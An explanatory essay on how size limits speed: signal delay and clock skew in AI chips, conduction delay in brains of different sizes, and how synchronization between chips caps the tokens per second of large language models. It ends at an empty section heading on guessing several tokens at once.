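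Designers use the saving to make AI chips larger. The Pentium 4 570J had an area of 112 mm^2, compared with 826 mm^2 for the A100 and 814 mm^2 for the H100. The A100 and H100 can hardly get any bigger, because standard lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon, expose a field of at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm^2) at a time. To make a larger chip, a manufacturer has to connect several dies (single pieces of silicon) in one package, or join neighbouring exposures on a wafer, as Cerebras does.

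The lithography limit comes from manufacturing and has little to do with signal delay. Wires also account for only a small part of the waiting inside these chips. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an A100 needs about 30 cycles to read from the small memory next to its processing units, and 200 to 350 cycles to read from the larger memory they all share. At 1.41 GHz, the slower read takes 140 to 250 nanoseconds. Even if the request and the answer each travelled 50 mm along wires like those in the table, the round trip would take only 8 nanoseconds. Most of the remaining time must go on finding the data, passing through switches and waiting for other requests.

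### How much of a chip one cycle can reach

Around 2000, several engineers warned that processors would soon be too big for a signal to cross in one clock cycle. In *Will Physical Scalability Sabotage Performance Gains?*, Matzke (1997) predicted that at 60 nanometres and 2.5 GHz, a signal would cover only 5 percent of the length of a 32 mm chip in one cycle. This was pessimistic about wire speed, since at Ho and colleagues' figure of 80 ps per millimetre, a signal would travel about three times as far.

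In the best-known forecast, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a signal on a 35-nanometre chip of 937 mm^2 could reach 1.4 percent of the area in one cycle at 5 GHz, and less than 0.4 percent at 10 GHz. A cycle at 5 GHz lasts 200 ps, in which a signal travels 2.6 mm. On-chip wires run along a grid, so the reachable area is a diamond of 2 × 2.6^2, or about 13 mm^2, which is 1.4 percent of the chip.

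"Clock Rate versus IPC: The End of the Road for Conventional Microarchitectures" (2000) concluded that designers would have to choose between a fast clock and doing much work per cycle, because with a fast clock most of the chip's memory is too far away to reach in one cycle. In the paper's simulations, conventional processors became at most 7.4 times as fast over 17 years. At the growth rate the industry was used to, they would have become 1,720 times as fast.

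If a design shrinks along with its transistors, its wires become shorter, and their delay roughly keeps pace. Other researchers argued at the time that there was therefore no wire problem. Ho and colleagues agreed that delay keeps pace in any fixed design. Their model implies that a signal's reach in one cycle would fall from about 26 mm at 180 nanometres to 3.5 mm at 35, but about the same number of gates would be within reach. But designers always use the new space for more circuits, and signals need more cycles to reach them.

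The forecasts of how far a signal could travel in one clock cycle were based on faster clocks than chips turned out to have, though clock frequencies alone can't show whether the wire models were right. In 2014, the 4790K ran at 4.4 GHz at most, below even the most cautious of Agarwal and colleagues' three assumptions. The forecast in the industry roadmap they used was 13.5 GHz. AI chips run even more slowly. If the A100's long wires are as fast as those forecast for 35 nanometres, a signal travels 9 mm in one cycle and can reach about a fifth of the chip. The heat limit kept cycles long, which made the delay problem milder than expected.

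The performance forecast was for conventional single-core processors, which the industry largely stopped relying on. Boyle lists the arithmetic operations that Intel processors can perform per clock cycle. The Pentium III of 1999 could perform 3, and the Knights Landing chip of 2016 could perform 4,608 across its 72 cores. This 1,536-fold increase in 17 years is close to what the old growth rate would have produced. But it is an increase in peak throughput, available only to programs that can keep thousands of operations going at once. Ho and colleagues had expected this shift away from single cores. They argued that designers could not keep hiding communication overhead from programmers, and that parallel machines with explicit communication would move onto the chip.

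### Keeping most messages short

Engineers deal with slow wires mainly by arranging the work so that few signals travel far. Caches, which are small memories close to the processing units, hold copies of the data that a program uses most. Larger caches take longer to access. Agarwal and colleagues found that at 35 nanometres, a cache with a seven-cycle access time can hold about 16 times as much data as one with a four-cycle access time. Designers therefore use several levels, with a small, fast cache backed by larger, slower ones.

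Caches save energy too. According to Patel and Singh's *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules.

Dividing the chip into many cores applies the same principle to processing. Boyle sees this as following directly from how wire delay scales. Long wires have to be thick, so a chip has room for only a few, but it can fit many short, thin ones. The natural design is a set of densely wired cores with a few broad connections between them. Knights Landing groups its cores in pairs, gives each pair a megabyte of cache, and links the pairs through a grid.

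A systolic array is a grid of simple cells, each of which exchanges data only with its neighbours. To multiply matrices, each cell can hold one number from the first matrix. At every tick it receives a number from the left and a running total from above, multiplies the incoming number by its own, and adds the product to the total. It then passes the incoming number to the right and the new total down. An array of 256 by 256 cells does 65,536 multiplications per tick. A larger array does more work per tick without needing longer wires, but data takes longer to get through it. Crossing the 256 by 256 array from one corner to the opposite one takes 510 hops. Google builds its AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units, around systolic arrays.

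### Can a growing array keep one clock?

Even if data only moves to the next cell, every cell needs to receive the clock signal. Clock skew is the difference between the times at which two communicating cells receive the same tick. If the skew is too large, one cell may send its next result before the other has stored the previous one. As long as the skew between communicating cells is small, it does not matter much if the tick reaches distant cells late, and several ticks can travel along the clock wire at once.

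In a single row of cells, the clock wire can run alongside the data, so each cell gets the tick slightly after the previous one. Manufacturing variations make some pieces of the wire slower than others. These differences add up along the row, but the delay between two neighbours depends only on the short piece of wire between them. A row can therefore be as long as the designer likes without slowing the clock.

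A designer can send the clock signal across a two-dimensional grid through a branching tree, with the same length of wire from the root to every cell. If wires of equal length had equal delays, every cell would receive the tick at the same moment. Real wires vary, so the tick can reach two cells at different times, and this skew can grow with the length of wire back to the point where their branches split. However the designer draws the tree, some neighbouring cells are on branches that split a long way back, and this distance increases with the size of the grid. Under these assumptions, no arrangement keeps the skew between all neighbours below a fixed limit as the grid grows. A large enough grid would therefore need a slower clock, even though all its data connections are short.

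Large grids are still possible, because the clock doesn't have to spread passively through a tree. In *Clocking arbitrarily large computing structures under constant skew bound*, El-Amawy (1993) proposed adding small circuits that process the clock signal on its way, and claimed that this keeps the skew between neighbours constant at any grid size.

The other way is to divide the grid into clock domains, each with its own clock and small enough for that clock to work well. A message that crosses from one domain to another may have to wait a few ticks before the receiving domain can safely accept it.

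### The two-square-kilometre chip

Commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued about a proposed machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in a neural network, which would need clock domains on an enormous scale. The proposer estimated that an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a network with 175 billion connections would need the silicon of 310,000 H100s.

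The objection was that such a chip would cover about 2 km^2 and that a single clock could run at only about 300 kilohertz. Those figures are for a chip with 10^15 multipliers, roughly one for each connection in a human brain, which would need as much silicon as 1.8 billion H100s at about 1,000 mm^2 each. The clock is limited to that speed if every tick has to cross the chip, because light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre.

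A single clock of that kind would have to run slower than 300 kilohertz, because the silicon would be 1.3 to 1.4 km wide and signals on a chip travel slower than light. At 78 ps per millimetre, a signal takes 78 microseconds to travel one kilometre, which would limit the clock to 13 kilohertz.

The participant who made the objection also suggested that a chip this slow might give off so little heat that its circuits could be stacked in many layers. This is right up to a point. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 1.8 billion of them at full speed would use 1.2 trillion watts. Switching power is proportional to frequency, so the same circuits at 300 kilohertz would use about 210 million watts, ignoring leakage. Stacking them makes the machine narrower, which allows a faster clock, but leaves less surface through which to remove heat. With around 400 layers, the machine would be 70 m wide and could run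 at about 4 megahertz if signals travelled at light speed. Each square millimetre of its surface would then have to shed about as much heat as a square millimetre of an H100 does.

The reply, that the machine would have many clock domains, disposes of the 300 kilohertz limit. The proposer pictured separate dies with optical links between them, each group of dies computing one layer of the network at full speed. (The reply mentions 10,000 dies, which is far too few for 10^15 multipliers at the H100's density.)

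But the million-fold speedup over a brain does not follow. The reply takes a human reaction of about 300 milliseconds, assumes that the brain passes the signal through 187 layers in that time, and gives the machine a millionth of it, 0.3 microseconds. Light travels 90 m in 0.3 microseconds, or about half a metre per layer. The reply assumes one metre of cable in total. If the 2 km^2 of silicon lies flat and the 187 layers share it equally, each layer occupies a square about 100 m wide, and a signal needs about 0.34 microseconds to cross one layer and 64 microseconds to cross all 187. The machine would then react about 4,700 times faster than the person.

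The objector is partly right that the time per token would be similar anyway. For a single input, most of the delay comes back as cycles spent waiting for messages. But with a single 300 kilohertz clock and one layer per tick, 187 layers would take 620 microseconds, about ten times as long as with separate domains. Separate domains are faster because a signal only has to get from one layer to the next, whereas every tick of the single clock has to be long enough for a signal to cross the whole machine. Still, raising the clock nearly 6,000-fold, from 300 kilohertz to 1.755 GHz, makes a single input only ten times faster.

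The machine can process many inputs at once, because each layer can start on a new input as soon as it has passed on the last one. If that takes one tick, the machine accepts 1.755 billion inputs per second and has more than 100,000 in progress at any moment. This throughput requires the full 1.2 trillion watts and inputs that do not depend on each other's results.

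## Brains: how size and conduction delay trade off in nerve tissue

Like a very large chip, a brain is limited by the time signals take to cross it, and nerve signals travel millions of times slower than light. Brains vary hugely in size but are built from similar cells, so comparing them shows what happened as one kind of intelligent system grew. An elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's, and according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. If the two brains had the same shape, the elephant's would be about 170 times as wide, so faster nerve fibres seem to have made up for less than half of the extra distance.

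### Why thick fibres are fast and costly

A nerve cell, or neuron, sends signals as pulses of voltage along a fibre called an axon. In a bare axon, the speed of a pulse grows with the square root of the axon's width, so an axon has to be four times as wide to carry pulses twice as fast. *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, 1995) gives the example of the giant squid, whose axons are up to 1 mm wide and carry pulses at 20 m/s. Some human sensory axons reach similar speeds at a width of a few thousandths of a millimetre because they are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation with gaps at regular intervals. The pulse jumps from gap to gap, so it travels about ten times as fast as in a bare axon of the same width. In axons with myelin, speed also rises roughly in proportion to width, rather than to its square root.

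Even with myelin, axons need a lot of room to carry signals quickly. If a brain doubles in width and signals must still cross it in the same time, they have to travel twice as fast. Each long axon must then be twice as wide as well as twice as long, which gives it eight times the volume. The brain also has eight times the volume, so keeping the delay constant uses up all the extra space, and only as many long axons fit as before. Bare axons would each need 32 times the volume, so only a quarter as many would fit.

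The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes signals travel only about 40 percent faster. That speed gain follows the square-root rule for bare axons.

Smaller parts would shorten the distances, but the thinnest axons are already close to the minimum width. The proteins that generate pulses sometimes open at random, and the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that a single such opening can set off a false signal in an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

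### Larger brains take longer to cross

As brains grow, long-distance wiring takes up a larger share of them. White matter consists mainly of long axons, while grey matter contains the cell bodies and local connections. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, explain why white matter grows faster. If every piece of cortex, the brain's outer layer, sends out the same amount of long-distance fibre, the number of fibres grows with the volume of grey matter, G. Their length grows with the width of the brain, or about G^(1/3). The volume of white matter is then proportional to

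G × G^(1/3) = G^(4/3)

Ten times as much grey matter therefore needs about 20 times as much white matter, or slightly less after correcting for the thickness of the cortex. This is the volume needed to make the fibres longer without making them any faster.

In *The corpus callosum in primates*, Phillips, Stimpson and colleagues (2015) examined how much faster nerve fibres become in larger brains. They used electron microscopy on the corpus callosum, the bundle of some 200 million axons that joins the two halves of the brain, in 14 species of monkeys and apes, including humans. Most of the axons with myelin were less than a thousandth of a millimetre wide in every species. From the widths, the team estimated that a signal takes between 11 and 38 milliseconds (ms) to cross the brain in an axon of median width, depending on the species, and 3 to 9 ms in an axon wider than 95 percent of the others.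 The heaviest brain had 97 times the mass of the lightest, which makes it about 4.6 times as wide. Thicker axons made up for only part of the extra distance in the larger brains.

Caminiti, Ghaziri and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution amplified processing with temporally-dispersed, slow, neural connectivity in primates*, found that callosal axons are slightly thicker in chimpanzees than in macaques, but no thicker in humans than in chimpanzees. They expect the delay between the hemispheres to be twice as long in humans as in macaques, and its range about three times as wide. Delays measured in living people are of the same order as those predicted for humans. In *Interhemispheric Transfer Time Asymmetry of Visual Information Depends on Eye Dominance*, the average transfer time in scalp recordings from left-handed volunteers was 9 ms over the centre of the head and 22 ms towards the back.

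A large brain can therefore send a few messages quickly and most slowly. This may be enough to keep distant regions coordinated, since the typical frequencies of brain rhythms often don't depend on brain size, as *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* points out. Slow fibres may even be useful. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* notes that axons joining the same two regions can differ considerably in speed, and suggests that long delays may not be just "a necessary evil".

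### Does delay make the hemispheres specialise?

In *Time is of the essence* (1994), Ringo and colleagues proposed that large brains avoid the delay between hemispheres by doing urgent work within one of them. They calculated that an average myelinated axon between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the human brain, takes over 25 ms to carry a signal one way. One crossing might be tolerable, but ten in a row would take about a quarter of a second. Thick axons are faster, but there are too few of them for finely detailed work. Ringo and colleagues therefore expected urgent, detailed tasks to be concentrated in one hemisphere, each alongside other tasks that use the same circuits. They predicted that elephants and whales would also have highly specialised hemispheres.

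Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, tested the idea by comparing brain size with paw, foot or hand preference in 28 species. If delay drives specialisation, species with larger brains should have fewer individuals with no preference. The team found no such relationship. They had also predicted that larger-brained species would have more right-handed and more left-handed individuals, but found more right-handed and fewer left-handed ones. Only two of their six preregistered hypotheses held up.

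This weakens the conjecture but does not refute it. Limb preference is only one form of specialisation, and several of the species were marsupials, which have no corpus callosum. The sample also contained no elephants or whales, so humans had the largest brains in it.

### Is the human brain near a limit?

Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick argued that no brain made of neurons could be much better than a human one. They measured intelligence by how many memories a brain can compare with a new situation in a given time, and treated every synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a memory. A signal therefore has to be able to reach all of them. If there are M synapses and each element of the network connects to I others, this takes log M / log I steps of about 2 ms each. More connections reduce the number of steps, but they take up space, so the signal has farther to travel. The paper compares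 three brains with 10^15 synapses:

| Connections per element | Steps | Width | Time at synapses | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (human) | 4 | 10 cm | about 10 ms | 10 ms |
| All the others | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

In the human brain, the two times are about equal. Cochrane and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain is close to the best compromise, and concluded that it is within 10 to 20 percent of the maximum.

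The total time is not shortest when the two times are equal, however. In their model, volume is proportional to the number of connections. With 1,000 connections per element instead of 10,000, the brain would be 4.6 cm wide, and a signal would need five steps and 4.6 ms of travel, or about 15 ms in all. The human version, with four steps and 10 ms of travel, needs 18 ms. Their graph also shows the best performance at about twice the human brain's volume, with the human brain 20 to 30 percent below it. They dismissed this improvement because a larger brain would suffer more from blows to the head, although they had earlier called that the least important constraint.

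Their result also depends on every signal having to reach every memory. A brain that can find the relevant memories without searching all of them could grow without slowing each response as much.

Their argument about thicker axons is stronger. They calculated that a brain with four times the volume, with all the extra volume used for faster axons, would perform only 25 percent better, or 15 percent after allowing for more blood vessels. They did not count the extra volume that axons need when they become longer, and including it eliminates the gain.

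Other constraints may have limited brain size before conduction delay did. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts brain cells across species, thinks the main one was food. Scientific American reports that other great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, which use about 9 percent of their calories, and that they may have to forage for eight hours a day. Humans have 86 billion neurons, which use 20 percent, and she believes that only cooking made it possible to feed that many. Primate neurons are also unusually densely packed. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human brain, and its signals would have to travel much farther.

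In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Laughlin doubts that brains have any hard limit and says that diminishing returns from each addition to the brain are more likely. This fits the evidence better than a fixed maximum, since neither the measurements of axons nor Cochrane and colleagues' model shows a size at which performance collapses.

### How much larger could a machine be?

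Bostrom supports his claim that machines have room to grow with a calculation, which AI Impacts reproduces. If any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a question and an answer within 10 ms, a signal has 5 ms to travel each way. The fastest axons carry signals at 120 m/s, or 0.6 m in 5 ms, and a sphere 0.6 m across has a volume of 0.11 m³. Bostrom's figure for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10^17 m³, about the size of a dwarf planet. This follows if signals travel at 0.7 times the speed of light, roughly their speed in optical fibre, and so cover 1,050 km in 5 ms.

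The figure of 0.11 m³ for brains is too generous, because it assumes that every long axon is as fast as the fastest. It is about 80 times the volume of a human brain. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that the thin axons that fill most of the white matter conduct at about 10 m/s. At that speed the sphere would be 5 cm wide, with about a twentieth of a human brain's volume. Human brains work even though most of their connections fail Bostrom's 10 ms test.

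A bigger problem is that the comparison gives the machine as much time as the brain. Bostrom assumes that neurons fire at most 200 times a second, so 10 ms is only two firings, but a 2 GHz processor goes through 20 million clock cycles in that time. A machine the size of a dwarf planet could therefore exchange messages at human speed, but its processors would have to wait millions of cycles for each answer. If the machine is to think faster than a brain and still exchange messages equally often relative to its steps, which keeps the delay ratio S constant, it has to shrink:

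| Speed relative to a brain | Round trip | Largest width | Largest volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 1,050 km | 6.1 × 10^17 m³ |
| 1,000 | 10 µs | 1.05 km | 0.6 km³ |
| 1 million | 10 ns | 1.05 m | 0.6 m³ |
| 10 million | 1 ns | 10.5 cm | 0.6 litres |

Bostrom lists the ten-million-fold speed difference between neurons and processors as a separate advantage of machines. A machine that used all of that speed would have to be less than half the size of a human brain. Signals in the machine travel 1.75 million times as fast as in the best axons, so with any speedup beyond that, the machine can't be larger than a brain. But at 1,000 times human speed, it could be a kilometre wide if signal travel were the only delay. Machines can therefore be both much larger and much faster than brains, but they can't reach the maximum size and the maximum speed at once.

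### The modular mind

These size limits assume that distant parts need to communicate constantly, but the parts of Sandberg's modular mind do not. Human reflexes work similarly, since a signal can go through the spinal cord and back to a muscle without a decision from the brain.

How large such a mind can be depends on how often its modules have to wait for each other. Suppose a local step takes 1 ms and an answer from the far side of the brain takes 50 ms, twice Ringo and colleagues' one-way delay. If one step in 100 needs a distant answer, the average step takes 1.5 ms. In a brain ten times as wide with equally fast axons, the distant answer takes 500 ms and the average step 6 ms. The average returns to 1.5 ms if only one step in 1,000 needs a distant answer. A modular mind can therefore grow without slowing down if its parts depend on each other less often as the distance between them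 increases.

Brains do seem to have changed in this direction. CARTA's *Corpus Callosum Size* describes brain scans of 11 primate species, which show that the corpus callosum grows more slowly than the cortex it connects. Humans have the smallest one relative to brain size. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that large brains group neurons with similar functions into modules because they cannot connect all their neurons as well as small brains do. He sees this as a way of coping with size rather than a sign of greater intelligence.

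Different parts of a brain can also work at different speeds. *A Large-Scale Circuit Mechanism for Hierarchical Dynamical Processing in the Primate Cortex* (Chaudhuri, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2015) presents a model of the macaque cortex in which sensory areas respond quickly and cognitive areas combine information slowly. This matches Sandberg's picture of fast modules under slower levels. But the model's areas also differ in strength of excitation, so it does not show that long distances caused the difference in speed.

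A more direct test comes from patients whose corpus callosum was cut to control epilepsy. *Split-Brain Babies?* reports that they manage daily life with surprisingly little impairment, although careful tests show that each hemisphere acts on the information available to it, much as if two people shared one body. Some signals still pass through deeper parts of the brain, and the patients learn to compensate. Two large modules can evidently do a lot with little communication, but they become less unified.

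Scientific American describes a study of 29 healthy people by Edward Bullmore and his collaborators, in which those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that losing long connections would make a brain worse at demanding work.

Brains are a limited guide to machines because evolution varied their size far more than the speed of their parts. Engineers can change both, and they can use optical fibre, which doesn't have to be thicker to carry signals farther at the same speed. Researchers also can't learn from brains how often the parts of an artificial system need to exchange information, but they can test this directly with groups of AI agents.

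## Running a model: how its size limits its speed

A language model generates tokens one after another, so the time per token determines how long a chain of reasoning takes. Each token takes more work in a larger model, and that work usually has to be spread over more chips, which then wait for each other.

### From one token to the next

A model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion of them in 126 layers. They sit in memory chips beside the processor, because the memory on the processor is far too small. To produce a token, the processor fetches the weights of the first layer, multiplies them by the numbers that represent the text so far, and adds up the products. The sums are the input to the next layer, so each layer has to wait for the one before it. The last layer's output determines the new token. The processor adds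 this token to the text and starts again from the first layer.

A chip uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per token, so fetching a weight takes much longer than using it. The standard chip in the study by Davies and colleagues reads 4 terabytes per second and performs 2,250 trillion operations per second. At one byte per weight, the chip would take 101 milliseconds to read all of Llama 3 405B and 0.36 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token.

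Splitting each layer across several chips, called tensor parallelism, shortens both times because each chip reads and multiplies only its share of the layer. The chips then have to add up their partial sums and each receive the total, an operation called an all-reduce, before any of them can continue. Giving whole layers to different chips, called pipeline parallelism, avoids most of this communication. It raises throughput, but a single token arrives no sooner because it still has to pass through every chip in turn.

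Davies and colleagues combine these parts in one formula:

time per token = max(compute time, reading time) + exposed delay

Only the longer of the first two times counts, because a chip can do arithmetic on some weights while it fetches others. The exposed delay is time when the chips can do no useful work, mostly because they are synchronizing. At the study's three synchronizations per layer, this model needs 378 per token. Each synchronization takes 1.5 µs on a large machine but 0.2 µs on one with fewer than 16 chips.

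| Chips | Reading | Synchronization | Total | Tokens per second | Study's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.66 ms | 0.08 ms | 12.73 ms | 79 | 86 |
| 32 | 3.16 ms | 0.57 ms | 3.73 ms | 268 | 290 |
| 128 | 0.79 ms | 0.57 ms | 1.36 ms | 736 | 776 |

The study's figures are for one user and a text of about 4,000 tokens. They are slightly higher than the formula gives with round numbers, but the difference disappears if a terabyte means 2^40 bytes. The time spent on arithmetic never matters here, since 128 chips need only 3 µs for it.

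Sixteen times as many chips make the model only nine times as fast, because the 128-chip machine spends 42 percent of its time synchronizing, compared with less than 1 percent for the 8-chip machine. Even with infinitely fast memory, 378 synchronizations per token at 1.5 µs each would limit the model to about 1,760 tokens per second.

At 10,000 tokens per second, each token would have to be ready in 100 µs. That leaves 0.26 µs for each synchronization, even if reading took no time. The current version of *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) concludes that going well beyond 10,000 would take fundamental advances in algorithms as well as better hardware. The earlier version included smaller models and shorter texts among the options.

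### Sharing the chips among many users

A machine that serves one user this quickly wastes nearly all of its computing power. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 terabytes of weights on 20 H100 chips. Reading the weights takes 27 ms, but the arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 ms, so the chips use about 0.2 percent of their computing power.

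The remedy is to process many users' requests together in a batch. The chips read each weight once and use it for every request in the batch, so total output grows with the number of requests, called the batch size, while the time per token hardly changes. On the chip in the NVIDIA study, about 280 requests can share one reading of the weights before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading.

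Each request also has its own key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the user's text so far. The chips have to read this cache again for every token. For Llama 3 405B, it takes up about 1 gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 15.75 gigabytes at 64,000. The table below is for 128 chips and texts of 4,000 tokens. The first and last rows are from the study, and I calculated the middle one with the study's formula.

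| Users at once | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 776 | 776 |
| 32 | 740 | 24,000 |
| 12,000 (memory full) | 28 | 337,000 |

Serving 32 users at once instead of one reduces each user's speed by 5 percent and cuts the cost per token by a factor of about 30. Beyond a few hundred users, any further increase in total output slows everyone down. Sharing slows users more when their texts are long. At 64,000 tokens per user, the caches for 32 users take up 504 gigabytes, more than the model itself, and each user's speed falls to about 440 tokens per second.

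An operator can therefore increase speed by keeping batches small, but near the maximum speed, small gains greatly reduce efficiency. For the smaller Llama 3 70B with short texts, Davies and colleagues found that slowing from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second for each user multiplies the output per watt by nearly 30. Sankaralingam, a co-author of the study, says in the talk *Serving Intelligence* that a 10 percent reduction in speed typically gives seven times the efficiency.

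### When more chips make a model slower

The speed of 776 tokens per second is possible only if 128 chips can synchronize in 1.5 µs, a time Davies and colleagues took from demonstrations of other fast links. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the research institute Epoch AI's summary of its 2025 model, reports that one mode of NVIDIA's standard communication software needs 30 µs for an all-reduce on a machine with H100 chips, even for a single byte. At 30 µs each, the 378 synchronizations for each token would take 11 ms and limit Llama 3 405B to 88 tokens per second, however fast the memory.

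*LIMINAL* reports a mean absolute error of 7.6 percent when its predictions are compared with language models running on existing hardware. This is a large improvement on the earlier version, which predicted 146 µs for one multiplication that took 736 µs on an H100. Software delays that the formula leaves out caused most of that gap. But accuracy on existing hardware cannot confirm an assumption about faster links.

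*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's summary, assumes the opposite, that synchronization takes longer as the machine grows. In the paper's simplest model, the chips that share a sum are arranged in a ring. Partial sums travel round the ring once to be added up, and then the total travels round to reach every chip. Cutting each layer's table of weights both lengthwise and crosswise is most efficient, so a machine with N chips has rings of about √N chips.

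Let R be the time one chip would need to read the whole model, and h the time for one hop between neighbouring chips multiplied by the number of synchronizations per token. Then

time per token = 2h(√N − 1) + R/N

The first part grows with the number of chips and the second shrinks, so there is a best number. Setting the derivative to zero gives

N = (R/h)^(2/3)

shortest time = 3 × h^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2h

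Erdil assumes four synchronizations per layer and 1 µs per hop, which makes h 504 µs for Llama 3 405B. With the chip from the NVIDIA study by Davies and colleagues, R is 101 ms. The fastest machine then has 34 chips and generates 127 tokens per second. With 128 chips, the speed falls to 89 tokens per second, whereas Davies and colleagues calculate 776. At that size, a synchronization takes about 21 µs in Erdil's calculation and 1.5 µs in theirs.

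These assumptions err in opposite directions. Erdil points out that engineers would connect a large machine in a branching tree rather than in rings, so delays would grow more slowly than in his formula. The 1.5 µs is far shorter than the standard software achieved. The best number of chips therefore depends on how well engineers build the network, and no law of physics fixes it at 34 or 128.

The toy model also shows how speed depends on the AI model's size and the quality of the chips. If R is much larger than h, the shortest time is proportional to h^(2/3) × R^(1/3). R is inversely proportional to memory bandwidth, so speed grows with the cube root of bandwidth, and doubling the bandwidth makes the AI model only about a quarter faster. Karp and colleagues' model of a flat supercomputer contained the same cube root for the same reason.

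R is proportional to the number of parameters, so a model eight times as large with the same number of layers would take twice as long per token. Larger models usually also have more layers, which increases h. Llama 3 405B has 5.8 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B and 1.6 times as many layers, which is close to the fourth root of 5.8. If layers grow with the fourth root of the parameter count, the two effects together make the time per token grow with the square root of the parameter count. This gives Epoch AI's rule of thumb that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. A model 100 times as large would write about a tenth as fast, on a machine with about ten times as many chips.

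The formula assumes that a network can carry any amount of data at once. Epoch AI considers this reasonable when a model is run for speed, because bandwidth becomes the main limit only when chips exchange more than about 10 megabytes at a time. That would take batches of 500 or more requests per chip, far more than anyone would use when aiming for speed. The formula's results are also plausible. It gives a top speed of about 235 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight on H100 chips, and the fastest service on ordinary graphics processors in 2024 reached about 150.

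In this model, running at top speed costs only about three times as much per token as running as cheaply as possible, provided there are enough users to fill the batches. Spending more than that on additional chips would slow the model down.

### An estimate without the waiting

In 2022, Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* gave a more optimistic rule. A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. Each chip holds a square block of weights and applies it to a batch of inputs. Halving the block's width, its height and the batch size leaves each chip with an eighth of the arithmetic to do and a quarter of the data to move. Moving the data then takes longer than the arithmetic, so each pass finishes in a quarter of the time. The job uses eight times as many chips for a quarter as long, so it costs twice as much.

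Under this rule, an operator could keep quadrupling the speed by doubling the cost each time. The rule leaves out latency, which Steinhardt said would eventually stop these gains.

His estimate for actual machines did include some latency. He expected each multiplication to take 4 to 5 µs on a large cluster of A100 chips, including about 1.5 µs of latency. A model like DeepMind's Chinchilla needs 160 multiplications in a row, so a pass would take about 0.7 ms, compared with about 250 ms for a person to read a word. Latency makes up 0.24 ms of the pass, so the rule could make the model at most three times as fast as he estimated, or less if latency grows with the cluster.

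Steinhardt's method would spread the work over 512 to 2,048 chips. In Erdil's toy model, 512 chips running an 80-layer model would take about 14 ms per token, 20 times Steinhardt's figure. Erdil says operators cannot keep quadrupling the speed mainly because network delay grows with the number of chips. Services in 2024 took several milliseconds per token, much closer to Erdil's result than to Steinhardt's.

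### How fast does an AI think?

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), Erdil argues against using clock speed to measure how fast an AI thinks, based on how long a matrix multiplication takes. An A100 needs at least 4.5 µs for the smallest one, which is more than 6,000 clock cycles. A multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 µs. With 100 layers and two multiplications in each, a token takes at least 20 ms, so the model can write about 50 tokens per second, not far from human reading speed. He thought this explained why nobody offered much faster models.

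Later systems have far exceeded this figure. NVIDIA reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. *InferenceX Articles*, from the AI hardware testing firm SemiAnalysis, describe a model with 744 billion parameters that reached 500 tokens per second on a single server.

The figure of 50 tokens per second assumes that the chip has to be well used, so it is not a physical limit. At Erdil's minimum of 4.5 µs each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 ms, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second at very poor utilization. Operators have since accepted lower utilization, split multiplications across chips, and changed the models so that each token requires reading less data. They have also removed software delays. In the 744-billion-parameter example, the software combines all the work for a token into one continuous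 program, so the processor does not have to start thousands of small ones. SemiAnalysis reports that memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of chips, while the delay before the first data arrives has not improved.

Erdil's main point still holds, because even at 1,000 tokens per second, a chip with a 1.4 GHz clock goes through 1.4 million cycles per token.

He also claimed that there was "no meaningful sense" in which AI models thought faster than people, which was doubtful even then. In the discussion below the post, he estimated that a model producing 50 tokens per second might write 20 words per second, while a fast typist writes about one. At 1,000 tokens per second, the model would write 400 times as fast as the typist. He gave this little weight, partly because a brain's capacity for arithmetic, which he put at 10^15 operations per second, would be enough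 to run the models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He added that a model with fewer layers writes faster but worse, so a fair comparison has to hold quality constant. For example, chess programs on an ordinary computer in 1997 could match the best human players only if they had far more time.

A model's writing speed is therefore evidence of fast thinking only on tasks it does as well as a person in a similar number of words. Current models do those tasks hundreds of times faster than people, which is far less than the factor of a million that clock speeds suggest.

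### Guessing several tokens at once

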